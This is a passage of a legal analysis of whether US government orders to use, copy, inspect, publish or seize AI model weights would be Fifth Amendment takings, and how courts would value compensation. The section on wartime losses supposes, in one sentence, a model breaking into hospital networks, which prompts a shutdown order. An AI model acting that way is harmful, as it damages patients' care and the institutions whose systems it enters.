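### Rented servers and customized models

*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, notes that models serving customers often run on rented chips in shared data centers. A company can share a trade secret with a supplier that has a duty to protect it, so the weights should remain a trade secret if the developer's cloud contract requires confidentiality and the files are encrypted.

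When a cloud company hosts a developer's model, ownership is divided between them. If officials seized the cloud company's drives, they would take its hardware and the developer's trade secret, and each company could make its own claim. A cloud company that is also licensed to sell the model might claim more, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines the owner of a trade secret to include someone with a rightful license in it. However, a court would not have to use that definition under the Takings Clause.

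Ownership is harder to determine when a model has been customized. Suppose a bank pays a developer to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the bank's loan records. The developer may leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file. The original weights remain the developer's secret, but the contract could give the separate file to either company, and that file may reveal something about the bank's lending. An order for the complete model could therefore take property from both companies.

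The bank would need a promise of confidentiality to protect its records. Written Description (2025), a blog on intellectual property law, points out that OpenAI's business agreement includes such a promise but its ordinary ChatGPT terms do not. If the bank instead fine-tuned a published model on its own computers, the new weights could be its trade secret even though the original weights were public.

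### Distillation

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly this way. Mondaq compares R1's reported cost of about $6 million with the more than $2 billion reportedly spent on ChatGPT-5, though the $6 million covers only the additional computing for training.

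A competitor who distills a model ends up with different weights that produce similar behavior, so the original weights normally remain secret. They may be worth much less, though, once customers can get nearly the same answers elsewhere. An old model's weights might eventually have no value that depends on secrecy, and they would then stop being a trade secret. For a current leading model, distillation is more likely to reduce the compensation than to defeat the claim that the weights are property.

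A developer may also have trouble proving that distillation is illegal. The 2016 Act allows reverse engineering, and the developer willingly sent the answers to a customer. But a competitor that used false accounts or evaded technical limits would be in a weaker position. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

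The government could also distill a model, which means training another model on its answers to make an approximate copy. Developers' terms often forbid customers to train competing models this way. If an order for unrestricted use overrode that term along with the others, an agency could distill the model from answers it had paid for. The developer would then struggle to argue that officials had taken its weights, because they would never have accessed them.

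## Which forms of access would be a taking

A developer that owns its weights as a trade secret still has to show that the government took them. Courts treat seizing property differently from making it less valuable, even when the owner loses the same amount of money.

### The tests a court would use

A judge would first consider whether the government physically appropriated the property. Physical appropriation is a per se taking, so the government must pay however good its reasons were. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal program to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop without payment, including 47 percent in one season. The Hornes refused, and officials fined them about $680,000. Eight justices agreed that the program took the growers' raisins, even though growers kept a right to a share of any profit the government made from them.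 Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the duty to pay covers personal property as well as land. He accepted that the government could have limited raisin sales, perhaps at the same cost to growers, without physically taking anything.

The Court applied the rule to a much smaller intrusion in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The growers still owned and farmed their land, but the Court held, 6–3, that the state had appropriated their right to keep people out.

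If officials have not appropriated anything, the judge would consider whether a regulation has destroyed all of the property's economic value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a developer bought two beachfront lots, and the state then banned building on them. The Court held that a rule leaving land without any economically beneficial use is normally a taking. But it also warned that owners of personal property should expect new regulation to make some of it worthless. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about drug prices, the Ninth Circuit found it "far from clear" that the *Lucas* rule covers intangible property.

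Most other claims come under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city refused to let the owners of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the owners lost their takings claim because they could still run the station profitably. Courts now weigh three factors:

- how much the government's action reduces the property's value
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably relied when investing
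- the character of the action, including whether it resembles a physical seizure or a general program that adjusts benefits and burdens across the economy

Owners usually lose under this test, so a developer would much rather prove a per se taking.

The Takings Clause also requires that a taking be for public use, but this requirement will rarely help a developer. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Court let a city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the city expected it to help the local economy. Running a model for the armed forces is a far more conventional public use, even if a contractor runs it for them. The Court also said that officials may not use a public purpose as a pretext for benefiting a particular private party, so a developer might win if officials gave its weights to a favored rival to sell commercially.

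### Priority use

Priority use is the form least likely to support a worthwhile claim, because the weights stay secret and the government pays the ordinary price.

The developer could argue that officials had commandeered its computers for part of each day. Government lawyers might repeat an argument they made in defense of Medicare's drug price negotiations. IPWatchdog's *U.S. Government Says SCOTUS Should Skip Pharma Companies’ Challenge to Medicare Negotiation* (2026) reports that they told the Supreme Court the program was not a physical taking because it did not "compel the surrender" of property. The Court declined to hear the companies' appeals in May, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Denies Cert to Pharma Industry Challenges to IRA’s Negotiation Program* (2026), but that does not endorse the government's reasoning. The argument also fits a rated order badly, because the government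 maintains that drug companies take part in Medicare by choice, whereas a developer cannot opt out of Title I.

### Unrestricted use

An order for unrestricted use gives the government a broader license than the developer agreed to sell. The developer would compare its usage restrictions to a farm owner's right to keep people off the land. It would argue that, under *Cedar Point*, the government cannot take a right of entry without paying, even if the owner keeps everything else.

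The government would cite *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which the owners of mobile home parks challenged a rent control law. The Court found no physical taking because the owners had chosen to rent out their land, and the city was only regulating the terms. A developer that has already put its model on a military network resembles those landlords. If an order only struck out two restrictions, the developer would probably have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors, and it would struggle to show much financial loss. But the Court added in *Yee* that forcing an owner to rent, or forbidding it ever to end a tenancy, would be a different case. A developer that had ended its contract would have a much better claim if the government ordered it to leave the model in place.

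The Takings Clause is also a poor remedy for the kind of objection Anthropic raised in 2026. It provides compensation, and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance, not to how much the Pentagon would pay.

### Retraining

A retraining order would force engineers to work, but courts do not generally treat labor as property under the Takings Clause. In *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), the Court rejected a claim by jailed witnesses whom the government had paid a dollar a day. However, the Court relied on the traditional duty to testify, and there is no such duty to retrain a model. The developer has a simpler claim for its machines. If the government reserves several thousand chips for a month, it has taken the use of physical property and must pay for it.

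If the developer keeps the retrained weights and runs the model for the Pentagon, the government has acquired a service, but if the developer must deliver the weights, the government has acquired a copy of something the developer created. The developer may not want the new version, but the file could reveal most of what was secret in the old one, since retraining usually changes the weights only slightly.

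### Inspection

In *Cedar Point*, the Court was careful not to treat ordinary inspections as takings. It said that a search the law has traditionally allowed does not take a property right, and that the government may require access as a condition of a permit or license if the access is closely enough related to the reason for requiring one.

Federal testers with a valid warrant would come within the exception for lawful searches. The exception for licenses would not help the government, because developers do not currently need a license to train or release a model. A month is a long inspection, but a few people in an office do not take over the developer's business, and the weights stay with the developer. The developer's claim would be stronger if the testers took detailed notes on its methods and a government laboratory used the notes to build a competing model, because the government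 would then be using the developer's secrets as well as checking a product.

### A copy for the government

Delivering a copy is the hardest form to classify, because the developer loses only the power to decide who else may use the weights.

The developer would start with two recent cases: *Horne*, which held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, and *Cedar Point*, in which the growers won although they had lost only part of their right to exclude others. The union organizers in *Cedar Point* were allowed in for up to three hours a day, whereas the Navy could use its copy of the weights at any time.

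The government would reply that raisins and farms are tangible. The Supreme Court has decided only one takings claim about trade secrets, *Monsanto*, and there it weighed the *Penn Central* factors. The Ninth Circuit relied on this in *Stolfi* when it refused to apply a per se rule. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which urged the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, argues that courts analyzed every takings claim under *Penn Central* at the time of *Monsanto*, and that the Court treated secrecy promises as decisive and so in effect applied a per se rule. The first claim is wrong. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), two years before *Monsanto*, the Court used a per se rule to decide that a cable company's small box on an apartment building was a taking, so the justices knew about per se takings when they chose not to apply that rule to Monsanto's data.

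If the *Penn Central* factors apply, the economic impact factor may favor the government. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, $300 million of it from federal agencies. If agencies share the Navy's copy and nobody leaks it, the developer might lose most of the $300 million but keep its other revenue. Courts compare what the owner lost with what remains, and a 3 percent loss rarely amounts to a taking by itself. The developer would argue that the relevant property is the right to license the model to the government, and that it has lost all of that right. Courts are wary of dividing property this way, because almost any regulation destroys all of some narrowly defined right.

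The other two factors, the developer's expectations and the character of the government's action, favor the developer. A company that has always kept its weights closed can reasonably expect the government not to take them. The Court noted in *Penn Central* that "acquisitions of resources to permit or facilitate uniquely public functions" had often been takings. It cited *United States v. Causby* (1946), in which military planes flew as low as 83 feet over a chicken farm in North Carolina. The farmer still owned his land, but the noise killed about 150 chickens and ended his business, and the Court held that the government had taken an easement. Copying the weights for military use would be a similar acquisition, although it would not end the developer's business.

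A court would probably find a taking if the government kept a copy of the weights and used it for its own work. It might call this a per se taking or reach the same result by emphasizing the character of the government's action. The developer's case would be much weaker if officials held the file for thirty days, tested it and deleted it. A later leak would not necessarily give the developer a second claim. Courts generally apply the Takings Clause only to losses that the government intended or that resulted directly from what it authorized, and a theft by hackers might not meet either condition.

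### Publication and *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

Publishing the weights would harm the developer far more than giving the government a secret copy, since every competitor could then use them. Yet publication looks less like a traditional taking. When the Navy receives a secret copy, the government acquires something. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that public disclosure extinguishes a trade secret without transferring it to anyone, which makes the usual analysis awkward to apply.

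Musser counts only one case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets, the First Circuit's tobacco decision in *Philip Morris*. The Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The companies had spent heavily to keep their recipes secret, and the law gave them no way to seek compensation.

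The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was unconstitutional. Judge Bruce Selya considered it a per se taking, because publishing a trade secret destroys it completely. He saw "no principled reason to refrain from extending per se takings analysis" to trade secrets, a passage that xAI quoted to the Supreme Court. Judge Juan Torruella would have applied the total-loss rule only to land, but he thought the law failed under the *Penn Central* factors.

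Selya's reasoning would cover an order to publish weights. It would help a developer less against a copy the government keeps secret, because competitors would still lack the weights. The developer could borrow his emphasis on the right to exclude, but it would be extending an opinion that did not win a majority. Torruella's approach would require a court to look closely at what the government planned to do with the weights and how well it would guard them.

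The Ninth Circuit was much less sympathetic to trade secret owners in *Stolfi*, where all three judges rejected a takings claim against an Oregon law. The law requires drug companies to explain certain price increases and lets officials publish trade secrets from their reports when the public interest requires it. The state had received thousands of claimed secrets and published none. The majority reasoned that the industry was heavily regulated, that Oregon law had allowed some disclosure in the public interest since 1987, and that publishing part of a secret might leave much of its value intact.

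The companies had also made their case harder by challenging the law before Oregon used it, because they had to show that every possible disclosure would be a taking. A developer ordered to publish one complete weights file would not have that burden. PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026, second question). On June 22 the Court asked for the federal government's views (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

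### xAI's suit against California

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data, is the first important test of these arguments by an AI developer. The summary that a developer must publish covers at least twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law does not require anyone to publish weights. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law was a per se taking and, failing that, a regulatory taking. It also raised free speech and vagueness claims.

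xAI posted a short disclosure the next day and said that the disclosure revealed no secrets. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that xAI could sue because it faced a credible threat of enforcement if it disclosed no more. He refused a preliminary injunction on March 4. He agreed that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He therefore did not have to decide whether forcing a company to publish a trade secret is a taking.

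On appeal, xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court heard argument on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in the meantime, but xAI still has to comply with the law. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the judges could resolve it on free speech grounds or by agreeing that the complaint was too vague. They are also bound by *Stolfi* unless the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court overturns it, so a ruling that AB 2013 is a per se taking would be surprising.

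### Exclusive possession

The developer has by far its strongest claim if the government takes exclusive possession of the weights, because the property then passes from the owner to the government, as with the Hornes' raisins. A judge who doubted that information can be physically appropriated could still find that the developer had lost all economic use of the file.

A temporary seizure would also be a taking. In 1943 the government took possession of a coal mine for about five months to prevent a strike and left the company's managers in charge. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) that the government had to pay the company. A developer that lost control of a model for ninety days could rely on that decision, although the compensation would be smaller than for a permanent loss.

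### Wartime losses without compensation

The government has avoided paying for some severe wartime losses. Its lawyers would probably cite three Supreme Court cases, each of which fits some AI emergencies better than others.

In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at less than the market price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire 1918 production of steel plate and told the company not to fill Omnia's order. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing.

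A hospital chain that lost its AI service because the Navy's order came first would be in Omnia's position, as would a bank that lost access when officials seized a model. *Omnia* does not help the government against the developer, whose position is closer to Allegheny's. A cloud company licensed to run the weights on its own machines falls between the two. It could cite *International Paper v. United States* (1931), in which the government requisitioned hydroelectric power at Niagara Falls and a paper mill lost the water it had a right to draw. The Court required payment because the government had taken the water itself.

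In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), gold mine owners sought compensation for an October 1942 order that closed their mines. The War Production Board wanted their miners and equipment for copper and other metals needed for the war, and kept the order in force until mid-1945. The Court found no taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines. It considered temporary economic restrictions a minor burden compared with the other sacrifices of war.

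This is the government's best precedent for an order to stop using a model. Suppose a model breaks into hospital networks and officials make its developer switch it off for six months. The government gets neither the weights nor any use of them, so there is no appropriation. The government could defend the order even in peacetime, since owners have never had a right to use their property in ways that seriously injure other people.

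The precedent is less persuasive if officials shut down a safe model to free electricity or chips for military work. In *Central Eureka*, the Court relied on wartime conditions, and the order applied to an industry rather than one disfavored company. Gold also keeps its value underground, whereas a model may be obsolete when the order ends. In *Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, partly because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. A two-year ban on a leading model could destroy nearly all the value of its weights. If officials also took over the idle chips, they would have to pay for those whether or not the shutdown itself was a taking.

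In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the government owed nothing for oil terminals the Army had blown up, because the Army had destroyed them in the middle of a battle to keep the enemy from using them. The terminals belonged to several companies, and the Army destroyed them as Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941. The government paid for fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

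The closest AI equivalent would be officials wiping a developer's servers because a foreign intelligence service had broken into its network and was about to copy the weights. Even then, the developer could argue that there was no invasion and that disconnecting the servers would have been enough. *Caltex* does not support taking weights for the government's own use without paying. The Court distinguished older cases in which the Army had to pay for goods it seized for its own use, and the government paid for the fuel in Manila on the same principle. Musser notes that emergencies can excuse the government from paying for property it takes, but in the cases where they have, the government closed or destroyed the property rather than adding it to its own resources.

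### Promises of secrecy

If a developer gives weights to the government under a statute, the statute's treatment of secrecy affects any later claim, as it did for each batch of Monsanto's data. If the statute doesn't address secrecy, the developer would need what the Court in *Monsanto* called "an express promise", a phrase the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Stolfi*.

A developer that requested confidentiality under section 705(d) of the DPA could reasonably expect officials not to publish its weights. It would have more trouble claiming it expected absolute secrecy, because the president can lift that protection.

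Silence matters much less when the government takes the weights, because the developer has not agreed to any exchange. The government would have a weak answer to a takings claim if it argued that every AI company knew about the DPA when it trained its models. The raisin program had existed since 1949, decades before the Hornes challenged it, and the Court still required payment.

### Conditions on a license

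Congress could try to avoid paying compensation by requiring developers to deliver their weights before releasing a model, as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would. The government would call this a voluntary exchange, because a company that valued its secret more than American sales could sell elsewhere. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *Monsanto*, and the Ninth Circuit extended it to drug companies that sell in Oregon.

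The developer would object under the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, which says the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for permission. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if the couple let the public walk across their beach. The Court held that the condition was a taking because it had too little to do with the reasons for requiring a permit. Later cases added that a condition must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would cause. In *Horne*, the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for part of the crop.

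A court would therefore have to decide whether selling an AI model is more like selling pesticides or raisins. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Horne* partly because drugs, like pesticides, have a long history of regulation. AI models have no such history, although a model that can find flaws in banking software is clearly more hazardous than raisins. California has argued that xAI should have expected closer scrutiny even though generative AI is new. Hattingh similarly reasons that a company investing in a field with almost no rules could not assume that none would follow. This is a fair argument about summaries of training data, but a much less convincing reason to expect the government to keep a copy of the weights.

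The purpose of the condition would probably matter most. Officials who must decide whether a model is safe to release have an obvious reason to test it, and sometimes perhaps to hold its weights for a few weeks. They would have trouble connecting that decision to a permanent right for the Navy to use the model for logistics. The exchange is also harder to call voluntary when the model is already on sale. Hattingh makes this point about AB 2013, which covers models released since 2022, arguing that their developers can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

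## How much compensation would be owed

Once a court decides that the government has taken a developer's weights, it bases compensation on what the developer lost. The award could be ten times as large for exclusive possession of the weights as for a secure copy, even if the Navy does the same work with either.

### The owner's loss

The usual measure is fair market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923), a case about requisitioned coal, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an owner is entitled to the market price at the time and place of the taking, if there is one, and that judges have the final say on the amount. Congress can therefore suggest a price for weights but cannot bind the courts to it.

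The valuation date matters for a product that loses value quickly. If a model was worth $6 billion when officials took it in March, a rival's surprise release that makes it obsolete before trial does not reduce the developer's award. The developer can also normally claim interest for the delay in payment.

In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2003) applied a strict measure of the owner's loss. Washington State required lawyers and others who held clients' money to pool sums that were too small, or held too briefly, to earn the client interest after costs. The interest on the pooled accounts paid for legal aid. Brown's $90,521.29 was in such an account for two days, and he estimated the interest at $4.96. The Court treated the transfer of the interest as a per se taking but held, 5–4, that the state owed him nothing because he would have earned nothing without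 the program.

A developer could therefore win its takings claim and collect nothing. That might happen if officials copied the weights, tested them for a month and deleted them, and the developer lost no sales as a result. The developer also could not use the fact that the model had saved the Navy billions of dollars to claim more.

Compensation covers only financial losses. The Court remarked in *Brown* that a pacifist who has received just compensation cannot object when the government uses her former property to make munitions. Some financial losses usually go uncompensated too. *United States v. Fuller*, a law review comment on the 1973 case of the same name, lists legal fees, lost profits and lost goodwill among the losses that market value may not cover.

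### Value created by the government's own demand

In March 1942, a man named Cors bought a worn-out 47-year-old tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875. He spent $5,699.78 on repairs and did some of the work himself. That October the government requisitioned the tug and offered him $9,000. The Court of Claims valued it at $15,500 and attributed $5,000 of that to wartime harbor traffic and the government's need for vessels.

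In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for a price increase caused by its own special demand, which the Court called "hold-up value". Cors, the owner, could still be compensated for any value his repairs had added. The Court reversed the award because the lower court had not determined how much of the increase came from government demand in that market.

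Suppose a military crisis leads agencies to seek models that can run on closed networks, and the price of a suitable license rises from $300 million to $900 million. A court would deduct the part of the increase caused by the agencies' bidding, but not the part caused by banks and hospitals seeking the same kind of model. The developer also could not charge extra because its model was the only one that could do a particular military job.

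### Temporary seizures and going businesses

In November 1942 the government took over the Kimball Laundry Company's plant in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and kept most of its 180 employees. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers until the Army left in March 1946. A jury awarded the company rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776.03 for damage to the machinery, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider the customers the company had lost.

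In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court approved rent as the measure of compensation for the Army's temporary use of a laundry plant. The Court also held, five to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary loss of the company's customer base if the company could prove its value. The dissenters objected that the Army had no use for the customers, but the majority based compensation on what the company had lost.

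When the government permanently takes business premises, by contrast, courts usually award nothing for the loss of customers, because they assume that the owner can move and keep them. They make an exception when the government takes over a business to run it, as when a city takes over a water company, and the former owner cannot realistically compete. A developer that lost exclusive possession of its only good model might fit that exception. If it could offer the same customers a slightly older model, its position would be closer to that of a business that had moved.

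For a ninety-day seizure, the developer would claim rent for the weights and compensation for lost customers. The rent could be high, since the jury's figure in *Kimball* included normal depreciation and a leading model can lose much of its value in ninety days. The developer might also claim the cost of moving customers to another model. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), where the government had taken part of a warehouse lease, the U.S. Supreme Court let the tenant's moving costs count toward the value of the space.

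Officials might instead leave the developer's managers in place and direct them, as they did in the 1943 coal seizure. Pewee Coal, a mine owner, claimed its whole operating loss of $36,128.96 but received only $2,241.26, the part the trial court attributed to government operation. The company never asked for the rental value of its mine. Four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought the government should bear the losses of any business it runs. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses it caused.

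The difference matters for a developer that is still losing money. If it was losing $100 million a month before the seizure and $130 million a month during it, the government would owe it $30 million a month under Reed's approach and the full $130 million under the broader principle. Lower courts would have good reason to follow Reed, since there was no majority without him.

### Why weights are hard to price

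Developers almost never sell the weights of a leading model, so a court would have few prices to compare. When property seldom changes hands, *Kimball* allows other evidence, including what the property is worth to its owner. But that worth falls quickly as newer models are released. A developer whose weights the government has copied can still use its original, though the copy adds to the risk that the weights will be stolen.

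Market price would be the best measure of compensation if anyone could find one. The sale of a whole AI company does not give a separate price for its weights, because the buyer also gets the staff, the customers and the next model. The price of a hosted copy is a closer measure, but it depends on the license. A laboratory allowed only to run a model should pay less than an agency allowed to retrain and share it.

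Replacement cost is easier to prove but can be far from what the property is worth. In *Cors*, estimates made for the government put the cost of replacing the tug at $56,000 and its present value at $9,000. A model that cost $2 billion to train may likewise be worth very little if customers prefer a rival's, or much more than $2 billion if it succeeds. Replacement cost can still limit the price of a successful model, because a buyer would not pay $6 billion for weights it could reproduce for $2 billion in a few weeks.

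Courts do not usually award lost profits as a separate item, but they must consider expected profits, since the buyer of a profitable asset is paying for its future earnings. *Kimball* requires "solid evidence" for the value of something intangible. A young company's forecasts might not meet that standard, and using its share price would make the award depend partly on market sentiment. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) described stock valuations as historically high in August and reported some observers' concerns that returns on AI investment could come more slowly than expected.

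A license fee is the most natural measure for a copy of the weights, because the government gets to use something that the owner can keep using. Courts already take this approach to patents, often awarding a reasonable royalty when an agency uses a patented invention without permission.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer spent $2 billion training a model and expects $6 billion in future profit from it, measured in today's money. Sales to the government account for $0.4 billion of that profit and sales to other customers for $5.6 billion.

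If officials take exclusive possession, the developer loses about $6 billion, assuming a replacement model would arrive too late to be worth selling. It can't add the $2 billion it spent on training, because it would have spent that money anyway. The government would try to reduce the figure by showing that the developer could train an equivalent model. If that took eight months and $2 billion, and the developer lost $1.5 billion in profit while it waited, the loss would be $3.5 billion.

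If officials take a secure copy instead, the developer loses its government sales and keeps the rest of its business, unless someone steals the copy and publishes it. Suppose the copy adds a 3 percent chance of a leak that would destroy the other $5.6 billion. The expected loss is then

$0.4 billion + (0.03 × $5.6 billion) = $0.4 billion + $0.168 billion = $0.568 billion.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a leak:

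| Added chance of a leak | Expected loss from a leak | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0.4 billion |
| 1% | $0.056 billion | $0.456 billion |
| 3% | $0.168 billion | $0.568 billion |
| 10% | $0.56 billion | $0.96 billion |
| 25% | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

If the chance of a leak is above about 7 percent, the leak risk costs the developer more than the lost sales. That percentage should include only the risk that the government's copy adds, since thieves could already attack the developer's own servers. The calculation somewhat overstates the loss, because the developer would already have earned part of the $5.6 billion by the time a leak happened.

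The government could dispute the $0.4 billion too, because it was never obliged to keep buying. In *Fuller*, the Supreme Court held that a rancher was not owed compensation for the value that revocable federal grazing permits added to his land. But the government normally stops using a model when it stops buying it. Here it would keep using the model without paying, so the developer could reasonably describe the $0.4 billion as the price of what the government took.

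Compensation is harder to determine for a developer that has always refused to sell to the military. It loses no government sales, so if the copy were perfectly secure, the developer's net loss would be zero. Yet a willing buyer might have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a license. *Valuing Interest* (Serkin, 2004) identified this tension after *Brown*, contrasting the Court's net-harm rule with the traditional standard of fair market value.

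Fair market value seems the better choice for weights because the developer could have sold a license and chose not to, whereas Brown could not have earned any net interest under the state's rules. *Kimball* also supports a license fee. The justices rejected comparing the plant's value before and after the seizure, partly because an owner whose property held its value would often get nothing for years of use.

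In the example, $0.568 billion is roughly the lowest fee a willing developer would accept for the copy. In a real negotiation, the developer would ask for more if it knew the Navy was desperate, but a court would exclude the extra amount.

### Whether courts would pay for leak risk

If the developer asks for $168 million when officials take the copy, they will say that nobody has stolen anything and that 3 percent is a guess. If it waits for a leak, officials will say that hackers caused the loss. *Kimball* gives the government some support against the early claim, since the justices accepted that compensation may leave out speculative losses.

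The developer's best reply is that buyers pay less for a riskier asset. Suppose an investor would have paid $6 billion for the rights to the model last week, but offers $5.3 billion now that the Navy has a copy. The developer has already lost $700 million, whether or not the weights leak. Some courts accept this reasoning for land. In *Criscuola v. Power Authority* (1993), New York's highest court held that owners could recover for a fall in market value caused by fear of high-voltage power lines, without proving that the fear was reasonable.

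A federal court would probably award compensation for the risk of a leak if the developer had evidence from real buyers, insurers or lenders. It would be less likely to accept a percentage that an expert had chosen for the trial. Records of leaks from similar government networks would help the developer's case, but agencies would probably classify them.

### Taking control of Anthropic

Officials who did not want to pay for a leading model might try to take control of its developer instead. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) argued in November that the government might get control of Anthropic for much less than $1.4 trillion, the company's target valuation for its stock market debut. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust will hold a Class T share that lets it appoint most of the board, and Founder LLC will hold a Class F share with 50.1 percent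 of the votes. Neither share carries any claim to the company's economic value. The government could take only those two shares.

Porcaro did not expect the price to be zero, because control of Anthropic is plainly worth something. The compensation rules partly support him. Under *Kimball*, the government owes compensation only for value that one owner could transfer to another. Control might have little transferable value if the trust and Founder LLC cannot sell their shares, however much officials want it, but rival bidders might value it very highly if they can.

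Porcaro's argument about the other shareholders is weaker. He thought they might have a "surprisingly weak case" because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which may put its mission ahead of profit, and because its filing warns that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests. But investors who accept that risk from a trust have not agreed to let the Pentagon run the company for its own purposes.

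*Pewee Coal* is a useful precedent for claiming compensation. In 1943, the government took no shares in the company, but it made the mine's officials its agents, flew the American flag and put up signs reading "United States Property". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the company's property. If a government-controlled board gave the Navy a free copy of Claude's weights, a court could similarly base compensation on the value of the copy rather than the value of the two shares.

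The discount is more plausible if officials leave the business alone. Investors would keep their claim to the profits, and the share price might barely change. If the price fell 20 percent from the target valuation, investors would lose $280 billion, but the government could call that loss an indirect effect of taking someone else's shares. The government would also need legal authority to take the shares, and the plant-seizure laws cover factories and their output, not stock. Porcaro acknowledged that a court might be skeptical of such a novel seizure and that engineers could leave.

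### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking shares openly through the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI businesses, including developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. These companies would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. A commission would vote the government's shares and choose representatives for the company's board. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, put the resulting fund at $7 trillion.

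In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argued that the plan is an obvious taking, because stock is private property and taking half of it is still confiscation. He rejected the label "tax" because Congress could use it to take half of anyone's house, and because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

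Somin has a good point about control, but the case is less clear than he suggests. Courts give Congress wide freedom to tax, and the Supreme Court has said that taxes are not takings. Somin was responding to a newspaper article by Sanders, but under the bill's text existing shareholders would keep every share they own, and the government would answer that it was taxing the company. The shareholders would still end up owning half as much of the company, and a court might well care more about that than about whether the government's shares were newly issued.

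Even if Somin is right, it does not follow that an order for a copy of the weights is a taking. Under the Sanders plan, the company would keep its weights and its shareholders would bear the loss, and many of their shares would have a market price. With a forced copy, shareholders would keep their stakes, but the company would lose exclusive control of an asset that has no market price. The Navy could also pay compensation for a copy and still have what it wanted, whereas if Congress had to pay full value for half of every large AI company, the new fund would cost the public about as much as it was worth.

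In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies public ownership by arguing that AI companies built their models on humanity's "collective intelligence". A court would be unlikely to reduce a developer's award for that reason. Somin notes that writers and artists whose work a company used unlawfully can bring their own claims.

### Why a claims procedure protects a statute

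Congress could make a law on access to weights more likely to survive a court challenge by including a way for developers to claim payment. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays, so a judge has much less reason to strike down a law that gives owners a reliable way to get paid. Musser recommends such a procedure, contrasting the Massachusetts tobacco law, which had none, with the pesticide law in *Monsanto*, which sent companies to arbitration first. Leaving out a procedure matters less in a federal law than in a state law, because developers can usually sue the federal government for compensation even when a statute does not mention it.

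The shipping law in *Cors* is a workable template. Like Title II of the DPA, it let the owner take 75 percent of the agency's figure at once and sue for the rest. Cors could collect $6,750 while he argued that his tug was worth $20,000. For model weights, Congress could add a panel of valuation experts with security clearances, who could examine a developer's costs and contracts without making them public. Judges would still need the power to review the amount.

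A statute could also solve the leak problem by promising to pay if the weights leaked from a government system. In the worked example, the developer would receive $0.4 billion at the start and up to $5.6 billion more if a leak destroyed its remaining business. The two sides would not have to agree on whether the risk of a leak was 1 percent or 10 percent. They might argue over whose copy had leaked, so the statute would need to say which side has the burden of proof. Congress would also have to authorize the money.

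## How a developer could challenge an order in court

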